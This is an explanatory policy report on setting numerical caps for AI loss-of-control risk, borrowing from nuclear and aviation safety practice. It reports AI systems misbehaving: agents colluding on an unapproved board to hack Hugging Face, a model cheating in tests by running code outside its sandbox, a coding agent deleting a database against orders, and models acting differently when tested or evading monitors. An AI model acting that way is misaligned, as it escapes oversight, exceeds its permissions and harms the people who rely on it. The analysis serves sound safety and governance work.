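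*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two principles of Altman and Brockman's plan. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

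They suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into a useful assistant. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N words (strictly, pieces of words) that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better, so the limit would be a minimum. The exponent in the formula for perplexity is called the pretraining loss.

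Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving science problems. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warned that a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that companies could use the delay to find better training methods.

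There is good evidence that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models with downloadable weights and the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that also held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a cap made every company concentrate on the later stages.

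In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show how a company could game a perplexity limit. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would give correct words containing that letter a probability of zero. Its perplexity would then be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but perhaps not subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and could then advance very quickly if the limit were lifted or broken.

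They support the proposal anyway. A flawed limit could still gain time, and companies could improve it later. A specific number is also harder to fudge than a good safety argument, which is what Anthropic asks for. That seems right as long as somebody outside the companies does the measuring. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the more basic objection that the industry should not police itself at all. Writing about Amodei's essay, Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

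### Is a capability limit a risk limit?

A limit on capability is a limit on risk only if somebody has worked out how much risk comes with each level of capability. Suppose two companies have models with the same perplexity. At the first, the chance that the model seriously tries to escape control in a given year is one in 100, and the safeguards would fail to stop it one time in 1,000. At the second, both figures are one in ten. The yearly risk is

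0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ at the first company, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻² at the second

so it differs by a factor of 1,000 although both companies comply with the same limit. (The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.) In the same way, a cap on the power of reactors would treat a plant with a containment like one without.

A capability limit works best while models are too weak to take control even if they try. The safety argument then resembles the nuclear argument from physical impossibility, because it doesn't depend on the model's goals or on a monitor catching the model in time. Anthropic accepts that an early safety case can rest largely on what a model is unable to do. This argument gets weaker as models improve, and it can't support a limit set above human ability. Where it doesn't hold, safety depends on safeguards. The Altman and Brockman plan requires developers to demonstrate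 these safeguards, but it sets no threshold for how unlikely failure must be before they count as enough.

### What AI leaders expect to happen

Several prominent people besides Amodei have published estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is, including Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who used to work at Google. Grace and colleagues also surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, wording the questions differently for different groups.

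| Source | What the estimate covers | Period | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Musk, 2025 | "Annihilation" | Not stated | 20% |
| Hinton, 2024 | Human extinction because of AI | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI, any cause | Not stated | 5% (median) |
| Researchers, 2023 | The same, caused by inability to control AI | Not stated | 10% (median) |

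Only the last row is specifically about losing control. Amodei's figure is the broadest, and could include engineered pandemics or a dictatorship that depends on AI. The two medians can't both be right, because a catastrophe from one cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. Different people answered the two questions, and mentioning loss of control probably made it easier to imagine. Estimates that double when the wording changes are poor evidence of the true probability, though they show that many experts take the danger seriously.

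Even so, the contrast with other industries is large. A 10 per cent chance over 30 years, spread evenly, is about 0.35 per cent a year. Finland's limit for a large radioactive release from a new reactor is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, which is about 7,000 times lower, and such an accident would kill far fewer people.

These estimates are forecasts, and they don't show how much risk the forecasters would accept. Someone can put the probability of a disaster at 10 per cent and think that anything above one in a million is intolerable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how carefully developers train their models and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. A reactor's accident rate similarly depends on its design and its operators, and regulators still set a limit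 for it.

People who believe these forecasts but keep building AI usually give the reason in Anthropic's policy, that others would build it anyway and less carefully. On that view, a company is responsible only for how much it changes the total risk, and it could add little or even reduce it. Each of ten companies could sincerely believe this while the total risk stayed at 10 per cent, and no company or government has yet taken responsibility for setting a limit on that total.

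## Could a numerical cap be set for AI loss of control?

A government could write a cap into law, but no developer could currently show that its AI systems met it. A few people have suggested figures anyway.

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that if people accept one nuclear meltdown in ten million years, the acceptable chance of human extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He adds that current AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a present risk of about one in 1,000 a year. His starting figure is stricter than nuclear practice, where a typical goal for new reactors is one core damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years. Applied to that goal, the same reasoning would give a limit between one in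 a million and one in ten million.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a cap for one narrow use, AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. They suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million per year. To check this, analysts would draw an event tree, which starts from one failure and multiplies the chances that each safeguard also fails. Suppose an AI model reports a missile that does not exist once in ten years, backup systems miss the error one time in 1,000, and officers miss it one time in 100. The risk is then

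0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per year

or ten times the cap, before anyone adds the other ways in which an accident could start. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states were exactly at the cap, the total would also be close to one in a million. Saltini and Pan concede that these risks may prove impossible to quantify, or that even the lowest achievable figure may be too high. But an accidental launch is at least a single, recognisable event in a system with a known purpose, which makes it much easier to cap than AI loss of control in general.

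### Should AI borrow a number?

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting a limit on risk, although they would not rely on it alone. A company that sets its limit before it sees the risk estimate cannot decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable. If it measures every danger in the same unit, it can see whether it is devoting too many resources to one and too few to another. It also remains free to choose its safeguards, so the limit does not have to change when someone invents a better safeguard.

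A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about each step towards disaster. This would make it harder to aim for a convenient total, but it would not reveal a step that everyone overlooked.

Experience in other industries supports having institutions that set and enforce safety standards more clearly than it supports a numerical cap. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. In all four, governments commonly decide what risk is acceptable, developers must prove they meet the standard, and inspectors check afterwards. Britain's nuclear regulator fits this pattern even though it relies less on fixed numbers than its American counterpart. Behrens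 and Özcan also found that safety rules often arrived late. The United States introduced safety procedures for federal dams in 1978, after several major failures.

Some experts doubt that the nuclear and aviation numbers can guide AI at all. At the AI Action Summit in 2025, the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute brought people from both industries together with AI developers. The OECD's account includes the warning "beware the analogy". Some participants said that advanced AI keeps changing, has few past incidents to learn from, and has so many uses that its risks are hard to estimate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds. That is a good answer to the claim that a young industry cannot have limits, but early nuclear analysts could at least build their estimates from the failure rates of pumps and valves.

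Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI in weapons and critical infrastructure should meet the thresholds that already apply there, and they object to AI developers substituting weaker ones. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who held that in a democracy technologists should quantify risks and leave society to decide which to accept. They also argue that nobody can assess a general-purpose model in the abstract, just as aviation regulators certify a particular design and not vehicles in general. Their argument supports caps for specific uses of AI more than a cap on loss of control as a whole, since they regard talk of existential risk from AI as speculative.

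### What the cap would count

"One in a million" could refer to several units of exposure, and each would give developers different incentives.

| Unit | Advantage | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year | Limits the total danger to society | Somebody has to divide the total among developers |
| Model | Fits the decision to release | The total grows with the number of models, and an update may or may not count as a new one |
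| Training run | Covers danger inside the company before release | Misses risks that depend on how people later use the model |
| Hour of use | Resembles the aviation limit | The total grows with use |

For permanent loss of control, a yearly cap covering all models together is the best starting point, because every model adds to the chance of the same disaster. A cap of one in a million per year allows a chance of about one in 10,000 over a century.

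Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would suit the business cycle, but note that some harms take longer to develop. For example, a model might tamper with the training of its successor, and people might lose control only years later. A yearly cap would therefore have to cover the chance that this year's decisions lead to loss of control at any time. It would also have to cover harm anywhere in the world, because AI companies sell their services globally.

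The cap also needs a rule for deciding what caused a disaster. Koessler and colleagues mention the legal "but-for" test, under which a model counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. This works badly if two companies' models could each have caused the disaster alone, because neither would count as a cause and the disaster would count against no company's share.

Suppose governments agree on a worldwide cap of one in a million per year, and ten developers each release four models a year. With equal shares, each model gets

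10⁻⁶ ÷ 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸

or one in 40 million. If ten more developers enter the market, every share has to halve or the total doubles. Governments could instead base shares on computing power, but this would give the largest developers the most permission to take risks. Either way, a single developer outside the agreement with a risk of one in 1,000 would make the cap on everyone else almost irrelevant.

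The American rules for rocket launches are a useful precedent for the limit on each developer. Regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the old total of 90. A launch company can now accept slightly more of one danger if it reduces another. A combined limit would give an AI developer the same freedom, and would stop it from splitting one risk into several that each fall under the limit. But adding up the developers' estimates would still miss disasters that arise only when different companies' models interact.

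Many AI companies avoid setting a limit on total risk by measuring only how much risk a model adds to a baseline, such as a competitor's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that overall risk can then rise unnoticed. If each new model is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the last, risk could be 6.7 times as high after 20 releases, even though every release passed. Koessler and colleagues favour measuring added risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. AI loss of control has no existing level of risk to measure against, so a cap on it should cover the total.

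### From 1,000 deaths to eight billion

Regulators usually require accidents that kill more people to be rarer. The simplest way is to make the limit inversely proportional to the number of deaths, which keeps the expected number of deaths per year the same. If a regulator allows an accident that kills 1,000 people once in a million years, the limit for one that kills all eight billion people is

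10⁻⁶ × 1,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ per year

or one in eight trillion.

The value of a numerical cap depends heavily on the starting point. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which acceptable frequencies for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year. The frequency allowed under the Dutch nuclear rule also falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times rarer.

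| Starting point | Limit for 1,000 deaths, per year | Limit for eight billion deaths, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British limit for transporting dangerous substances | 10⁻⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels | 10⁻¹¹ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Dutch nuclear rule | 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ |
| Russell's suggestion | None given | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The loosest of these limits is more than 600 trillion times the strictest, and no regulator designed its rule for a disaster of this size. Russell's range is far looser than simple scaling would produce, because it requires extinction to be only 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown.

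Scaling also leaves out benefits. If advanced AI saved a million lives a year, this would offset a one-in-8,000 yearly chance of human extinction, counting only people alive today. Counting future generations too would make the acceptable risk much lower. Maritime regulators have tried to compare benefits with risks by estimating aviation's benefit per expected death, using company revenue to measure benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

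Deaths may be the wrong measure, since people could survive a permanent loss of control but have no say in their future. A regulator would have to decide how bad that outcome is before it could scale a cap to its severity. Separate limits for milder cases would avoid some of this difficulty. Russell similarly told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

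### Evidence for a very small number

On paper, enough independent safeguards could meet a cap of one in eight trillion. Engineers grade protective systems by safety integrity level. According to Khlaaf and West, a system at the strictest level fails between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the times it is needed. Suppose AI developers had safeguards that failed only one time in 100,000. With one safeguard, the cap would allow a dangerous attempt by an AI system only once in 80 million years. With two independent safeguards, it would allow one attempt every 800 years, and with three, 125 a year.

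A numerical cap therefore depends on safeguards failing independently, which is hard to defend for AI. A model that is clever enough to get past one safeguard is more likely to get past the next. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, similarly argue that in cyberattacks, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection.

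The failures may not be random either. Unlike a valve, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Good behaviour in a million tests may then reveal little about what the model would do outside them.

Copies of a model also share its flaws. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a model has a flaw that would make it resist control in some unusual situation, and a million copies are running. Either every copy has the flaw or none does, so there is a one in 1,000 chance that all million are flawed, including any that the developer uses to monitor the others. If each copy's chance were independent, about 1,000 would have the flaw and the rest could help catch them. The average number of flawed copies is 1,000 in both cases.

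A large number of copies doesn't make up for a short record. If a million copies run for four months without an incident, they accumulate about 333,000 copy-years. The 3/T rule for clean records then puts the rate below 9 × 10⁻⁶ per copy-year, which still allows up to nine incidents a year across the million copies. Developers also replace or change their models too quickly to build up a longer record.

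### Attempts at probabilistic risk assessment

Without an operating record, a developer has to calculate the risk from a model of how things could go wrong. Several groups are adapting nuclear and aerospace methods for this. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which assessors trace how a system's abilities, knowledge and access could lead to harm, then work backwards from possible harms to their causes. The assessors place each risk in a band and record their assumptions.

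Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break each scenario into three quantities:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it does

The group first estimates the risk without AI, then asks experts how much a model with a given test score would change each quantity in that estimate. A computer draws random values from the experts' ranges to show how uncertain the result is. The group has applied this method to cyberattacks, where past incidents provide some data.

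Another method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of how each factor changes the probability of others. It can represent a cause that affects several safeguards, but it soon requires more probabilities than anyone can supply. A factor that depends on ten yes-or-no questions needs a probability for each of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

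Jackson and colleagues discussed both approaches with 22 experts at a workshop. They report that most current models assume the factors are independent, partly because the number of possible links grows quickly, from ten pairs among five factors to 45 among ten. Most models also describe a single moment, although AI and its safeguards keep changing.

The workshop's most damaging point for a cap is that analysts can study only some of the ways AI might cause a disaster, so their total may be a lower bound on the risk. To show that a system meets a cap, a developer needs an upper bound. An upper bound is particularly hard to establish for loss of control, which has no historical analogues and no shared catalogue of steps like the one security experts use for cyberattacks. Nobody can check the predictions against outcomes without waiting for the disasters that the cap is meant to prevent.

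Few experts understand both AI and the danger in question, so some researchers use language models to make the estimates instead. Jackson and colleagues consider this promising but also circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system that is being assessed. A capable model might even give misleading estimates if it recognised their purpose.

Such calculations can still help developers choose safeguards, as they did at Loviisa. Two risk models may give very different totals but still agree on which safeguard would reduce the risk most. However, a method that can rank safeguards may not be able to show that a system's total risk is below one in a million.

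### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators face a smaller version of this problem, because a neural network has no parts with known failure rates. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It expects them to maintain the current level of safety, which suggests that machine learning will not get a looser standard than other equipment.

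EASA's proposal addresses AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). It prepares the industry for AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works together with them (Level 2). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's earlier *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* is limited to the same two levels. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described its approach as human-centred and based on the whole life cycle of a system.

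This resembles the development assurance that regulators already accept for ordinary software. AI developers could copy much of it for a system with a defined job and a human supervisor. It is a poor fit for a general-purpose agent that works unsupervised for hours, because there may be no fixed task to test the agent against and nobody ready to take over.

### Recalling a model

Aviation regulators tolerate temporary excess risk because airlines can correct a defect before it adds much to an aircraft's lifetime risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that guidance for AI includes a similar remedy. If a model in use turns out to be too risky, its developer should add safeguards, halt deployment or recall it.

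Recall is fairly simple for a hosted model, which runs on computers that the developer controls or rents. The developer can switch it off or move every user to an older version, much as airlines returned the A320 to its previous software. It can do this to all copies at once, which is impossible with a fleet of aircraft. Recalling the model mainly disrupts people who rely on the service, so the developer needs an older version that is both safe and good enough. If the developer also uses the model internally, withdrawing it from customers removes only part of the danger.

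A developer cannot recall released weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. The risk may also rise after release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that users can often restore harmful abilities a developer has suppressed, for instance by training the model further.

European guidance on aircraft repairs sets aside a quarter of an aircraft's lifetime risk for temporary excess risk. If regulators capped AI loss of control at one in a million per year and set aside the same share, the allowance would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

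| Yearly risk while the defect remains | Time until the allowance runs out |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.2 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 13 minutes |

A developer could probably withdraw a hosted model within nine days, and perhaps within two hours if it had practised. It could not meet any of these deadlines for a model whose weights it had released, so before release it would have to count the risk from all future use. A model with a risk of one in ten million per year, used for 20 years, adds a total risk of two in a million, which is twice the annual cap.

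The arithmetic is the same for an irreversible outcome, since a short exposure still adds little to the total. But nobody could correct the mistake after a permanent loss of control, whereas the FAA could still have grounded the 737 MAX after its first crash. Recall also works only while people can still shut the system down. If a model has copied itself to computers that its developer does not control, the developer is in much the same position as if it had released the weights.

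Allowing temporary excess risk therefore makes most sense for a hosted model whose misbehaviour people can contain and whose shutdown the developer has tested. If the defect could lead to permanent loss of control, the first estimate of the danger would be a guess, because the model would have just behaved in a way its developer did not expect. The developer would do better to switch the model off before estimating the risk.

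## What would practical elimination of AI loss of control require of developers?

A developer would have to show either that its AI system lacks something it would need to cause a permanent loss of control, or, with high confidence, that several independent safeguards would prevent one. A narrow system with few connections might meet this standard. Nobody has yet made a convincing case that a capable general-purpose agent with internet access does.

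Researchers have proposed many parts of the nuclear procedure for AI, but nobody appears to have assembled the whole. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal for "affirmative safety", under which developers must demonstrate that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts a hazard analysis method from other safety-critical industries. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether AI safeguards would fail together. Much of the rest is extrapolated from the nuclear guide.

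| Nuclear step | Equivalent for AI | Where the AI version comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define the release | Loss of control that is permanent, or that people could end only at ruinous cost | Stix and colleagues separate the degrees; the cut-off is extrapolated |
| Find every sequence leading to it | Search the whole system of people and machines for ways to lose control | Barrett and colleagues, for one simple kind of system |
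| Prefer physical impossibility | Withhold an ability or a connection | Stix and colleagues and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* propose similar limits; the strict test is extrapolated |
| Otherwise show high confidence | Independent safeguards, margins and lifelong evidence | Dung and Mai on independence; the rest is mostly extrapolated |
| Keep an emergency plan | Containment and recovery | *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* |

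### The outcome to eliminate

Nuclear designers apply practical elimination only to releases that they could not mitigate by reasonably practicable means, so an AI version needs a similar dividing line. Stix and colleagues provide most of one. "Strict" loss of control, which is permanent, clearly qualifies for practical elimination. "Bounded" loss of control ranges from about $1.4 billion of damage to just short of an existential catastrophe. They adapted the lower limit from a US government threshold for national-level events. Anything smaller is a "deviation", such as when an AI coding system wiped a database after its users had told it not to change anything. In 130 works, they found only 12 scenarios concrete enough to place on this scale. Eight were bounded, and the other four ended in human extinction.

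Ordinary defence in depth would be enough for many bounded events, but some would be intolerable even if people eventually regained control. The most drastic measures in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* include shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. Any loss of control that people could end only by such measures would be analogous to a large radioactive release, so a developer should also have to eliminate it. A loss of control that develops faster than people can respond would be analogous to an early release.

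Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain to fit their method. A rule against irreversible outcomes would have to cover disempowerment, since people could survive and still never regain control.

A reactor release also starts at a definite time, while loss of control may happen gradually, and people might not be able to tell when it happened. It would therefore make more sense to eliminate the conditions for it. The IAEA's design standard similarly covers "the possibility of conditions arising" that could lead to a release. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access, resources and ability to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They think economic and strategic pressures will probably bring society to that state, and that people would then have to keep preventing loss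 of control indefinitely. Their conclusion is thus closer to managing the hazard than to eliminating it.

### Finding the routes

The method that Barrett and colleagues adapted, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), builds on the work of Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works as designed. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, then draw the loop through which people control the system. They look for commands that people might fail to give, give needlessly, give at the wrong time, or maintain for the wrong length of time. Then they ask what could cause each mistake.

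| Part of the loop | Examples of how control could fail |
| --- | --- |
| People's rules for intervening | Limits are missing, vague or out of date; people relax them after a quiet period; people depend on the system too much to switch it off |
| People's understanding of the AI | They misjudge its goals or abilities; it behaves well only during tests; conditions change after testing |
| The AI system | It ranks its goals differently from what people intended; it disobeys a command that it judges to be unsafe |
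| Commands and feedback | They arrive late, wrong or not at all |

Few of these would appear in a fault tree built from the failure rates of parts. Barrett and colleagues tried their list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and many of the entries applied. This suggests that the list is usable, but an invented case can't show how many routes are missing from it. They studied one simple loop, in which people control a system already in operation, and left out groups of interacting agents, self-improving systems, malicious people and everything that happens during development. They also acknowledge that no hazard analysis method can guarantee to find every route.

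That falls well short of the nuclear standard, under which designers search every operating mode and every building that holds fuel. An AI developer would have to cover training, testing, internal use and every later update. It could also work from the top down, as nuclear analysts do. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists five things an advanced AI system would need to operate globally: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. For each one, analysts could ask how people might lose the ability to cut the system off from it.

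AI also creates a kind of route that reactors don't have. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay named after Leveson's book, is by a former risk modeller at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It points out that AI can in principle act on any level of its own oversight, from monitoring software up to company management and lawmakers. Even without malicious behaviour, automating research removes people who might have noticed and reported a problem. The essay describes loss of control as a series of breaches that can each make the next one easier, so a complete list of routes would have to include such sequences as well as single events.

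### What could count as physically impossible?

A nuclear designer's proof that an accident is physically impossible cannot rely on operators or active components. An AI developer following the same rule could either avoid building a dangerous ability into the system or leave the system unconnected to something it would need to cause a loss of control.

It is easier to check that an AI system lacks a connection than that it lacks an ability. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper on AI in nuclear plants, Bye (2026) describes a machine-learning controller that regulated the level of a tank in the chemical industry. Bye argues that engineers can test and trust such a controller if they confine it to limited inputs and outputs. A controller wired only to open and close one valve can't do anything else, whatever it has learned. This resembles the argument that a slug of unborated water can't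 be larger than its tank.

Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the tools and permissions its task requires. But software enforces most permissions, and it must block every forbidden request, much as a valve must close in time. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes barriers based on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around, such as hardware that requires cryptographic authorisation for autonomous systems. This hardware would be a stronger barrier than software permissions, but it would still depend on people keeping the keys safe, and usually on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard.

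A system that gives advice is much harder to confine, because it acts through whoever follows the advice. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate users into giving them more access. Confinement also reduces the usefulness of a general-purpose assistant more than that of a tank controller, because an assistant that can't run code or use the internet lacks much of what customers pay for.

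Withholding an ability would avoid these problems, since the system would be harmless however people connected it. As Dung and Mai note, the AI systems of 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, but a proposal to build nothing better would fail because the benefits of newer systems are too great. The developer of anything more capable would have to know which abilities to leave out. Stix and colleagues find no consensus on which abilities an AI system would need to cause loss of control, what those abilities consist of, or how much of each would be dangerous.

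In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and answer questions, with stated uncertainty, but not act. The design would leave out the pursuit of goals instead of limiting intelligence. This is a promising way to reduce the danger, but it would not make loss of control physically impossible. Developers would need evidence that training had produced a system without goals, and somebody could still connect its answers to a machine that acts on them.

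The usual safeguards on capable models don't qualify either. A monitor is an active component because it has to notice a dangerous action, and something then has to stop that action. Human operators don't qualify for the same reason. Bye also asks whether people could still intervene after a long time spent only watching, and whether there can be "human oversight without human insight".

Trained refusals, like the feedback that makes a reactor core lose reactivity as it heats up, are built into the system and work without anyone acting. But a reactor designer has to show that the feedback works under every combination of operating conditions, and nobody can do this for a refusal. Dung and Mai point out that people can still get around language models' refusals despite great efforts to prevent it. They also cite an experiment in which standard safety training failed to remove a harmful behaviour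 that researchers had planted.

Monitors, refusals and operators could still support a claim that loss of control is extremely unlikely, as relief valves do in a reactor.

### Mathematical guarantees

Some researchers hope to prove that even a very capable AI system is safe. Barrett and colleagues cite Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) and Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) as claiming that protection against loss of control requires provably safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects on that world, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI system will meet the specification, or will do so with at least a certain probability.

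The proof holds only if the model and the specification are right. Ord and colleagues found the same problem with any estimate of a very small risk. If there is a one in 100 chance that either the model or the specification is seriously wrong, the developer can claim only that the risk of catastrophe is below about one in 100, even if the proof gives a much smaller figure.

Dung and Mai similarly argue that a formal specification may define safety too narrowly and allow some catastrophes. (The software on the 737 MAX behaved as specified.) They add that provably safe systems might perform worse than others, in which case companies might not use them. It is hard to prove that a neural network is safe, so most of these approaches either avoid neural networks or depart from how developers train leading models today.

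Dung and Mai also mention Arvan's argument that perfect alignment is provably impossible, and one by Cappelen and colleagues that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. These are weaker objections to practical elimination, which requires high confidence rather than perfection.

Proofs seem better suited to the barriers around an AI system than to the system's broader effects on the world. Engineers can define exactly what it means for a device to accept only authorised commands, and other engineers can check that definition, but nobody can do the same for "does not harm humanity". Proofs about the barriers could greatly strengthen a claim of confinement, although the developer would still have to show that the barriers block every route out.

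### Do the safeguards fail together?

A developer who cannot show that loss of control is impossible would need several independent safeguards. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail at once only one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they always fail together.

Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques with seven general ways they could fail, and tentatively concluded that many techniques share weaknesses. For example, a sudden jump in AI ability could defeat several at once. They suggest giving priority to techniques with weaknesses that few others share, even if these techniques fail more often, and keeping others in reserve. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring and controls on deployment, which might fail independently of training.

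Events in 2026 gave reasons to doubt that such controls are independent. Over several days, a group of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the nonprofit evaluator METR, describes how the agents coordinated on an unapproved message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other worked together towards goals that none could have achieved alone.

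The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked at one incident, so their work gives no general failure rate. But it is strong evidence against treating agents as independent before the separation between them has been tested. A safety case that multiplied the failure rates of individual agents would have produced a far too low estimate. Barrett and colleagues' list would not have helped much, because it leaves out groups of agents.

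Monitoring worked better in a smaller incident during AISI's own tests. A configuration error had made a hacking task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on a service outside AISI's systems. This set off a security alert and caused no damage. However, AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a lower bound because the monitor it used to find them may have missed some.

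*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on AISI's tests of leading models before release. The tests found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. A developer therefore can't assume that a monitor that worked on one model will work as well on the next.

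Developers typically use one leading AI model to monitor another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The monitor reads the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down while planning them. If the two models have similar training, they may also have similar flaws. If auditors and incident investigators rely on the same written reasoning, a decline in how informative it is will weaken monitoring, audits and investigations at once, which nuclear engineers would call a common cause failure.

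### The rest of a high-confidence case

The IAEA tells assessors to look for common causes of failure in design, manufacture, operation and maintenance, and to justify any dependency that remains. For an AI developer, common causes might include the training data, the underlying model, the cloud provider and the few employees who can change the safeguards. Adding aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures would make the requirement stricter. A flaw in the model would count as one failure even if many copies monitored each other, so at least one safeguard would have to work without relying on that model.

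For reactors, Bye similarly suggests confining the AI and basing the safety claim on conventional backup systems. AI engineers may be satisfied with correct answers 94 per cent of the time, while nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. If an AI controller failed six times in 100, the backup could fail no more than about one time in 60,000 to meet that requirement. That is demanding, but engineers have long experience with conventional shutdown systems, and a reactor has a safe state to return to. A general-purpose agent that runs much of a company's business may have no such state. Bye also asks whether confined AI might introduce common cause failures that nobody has thought of yet.

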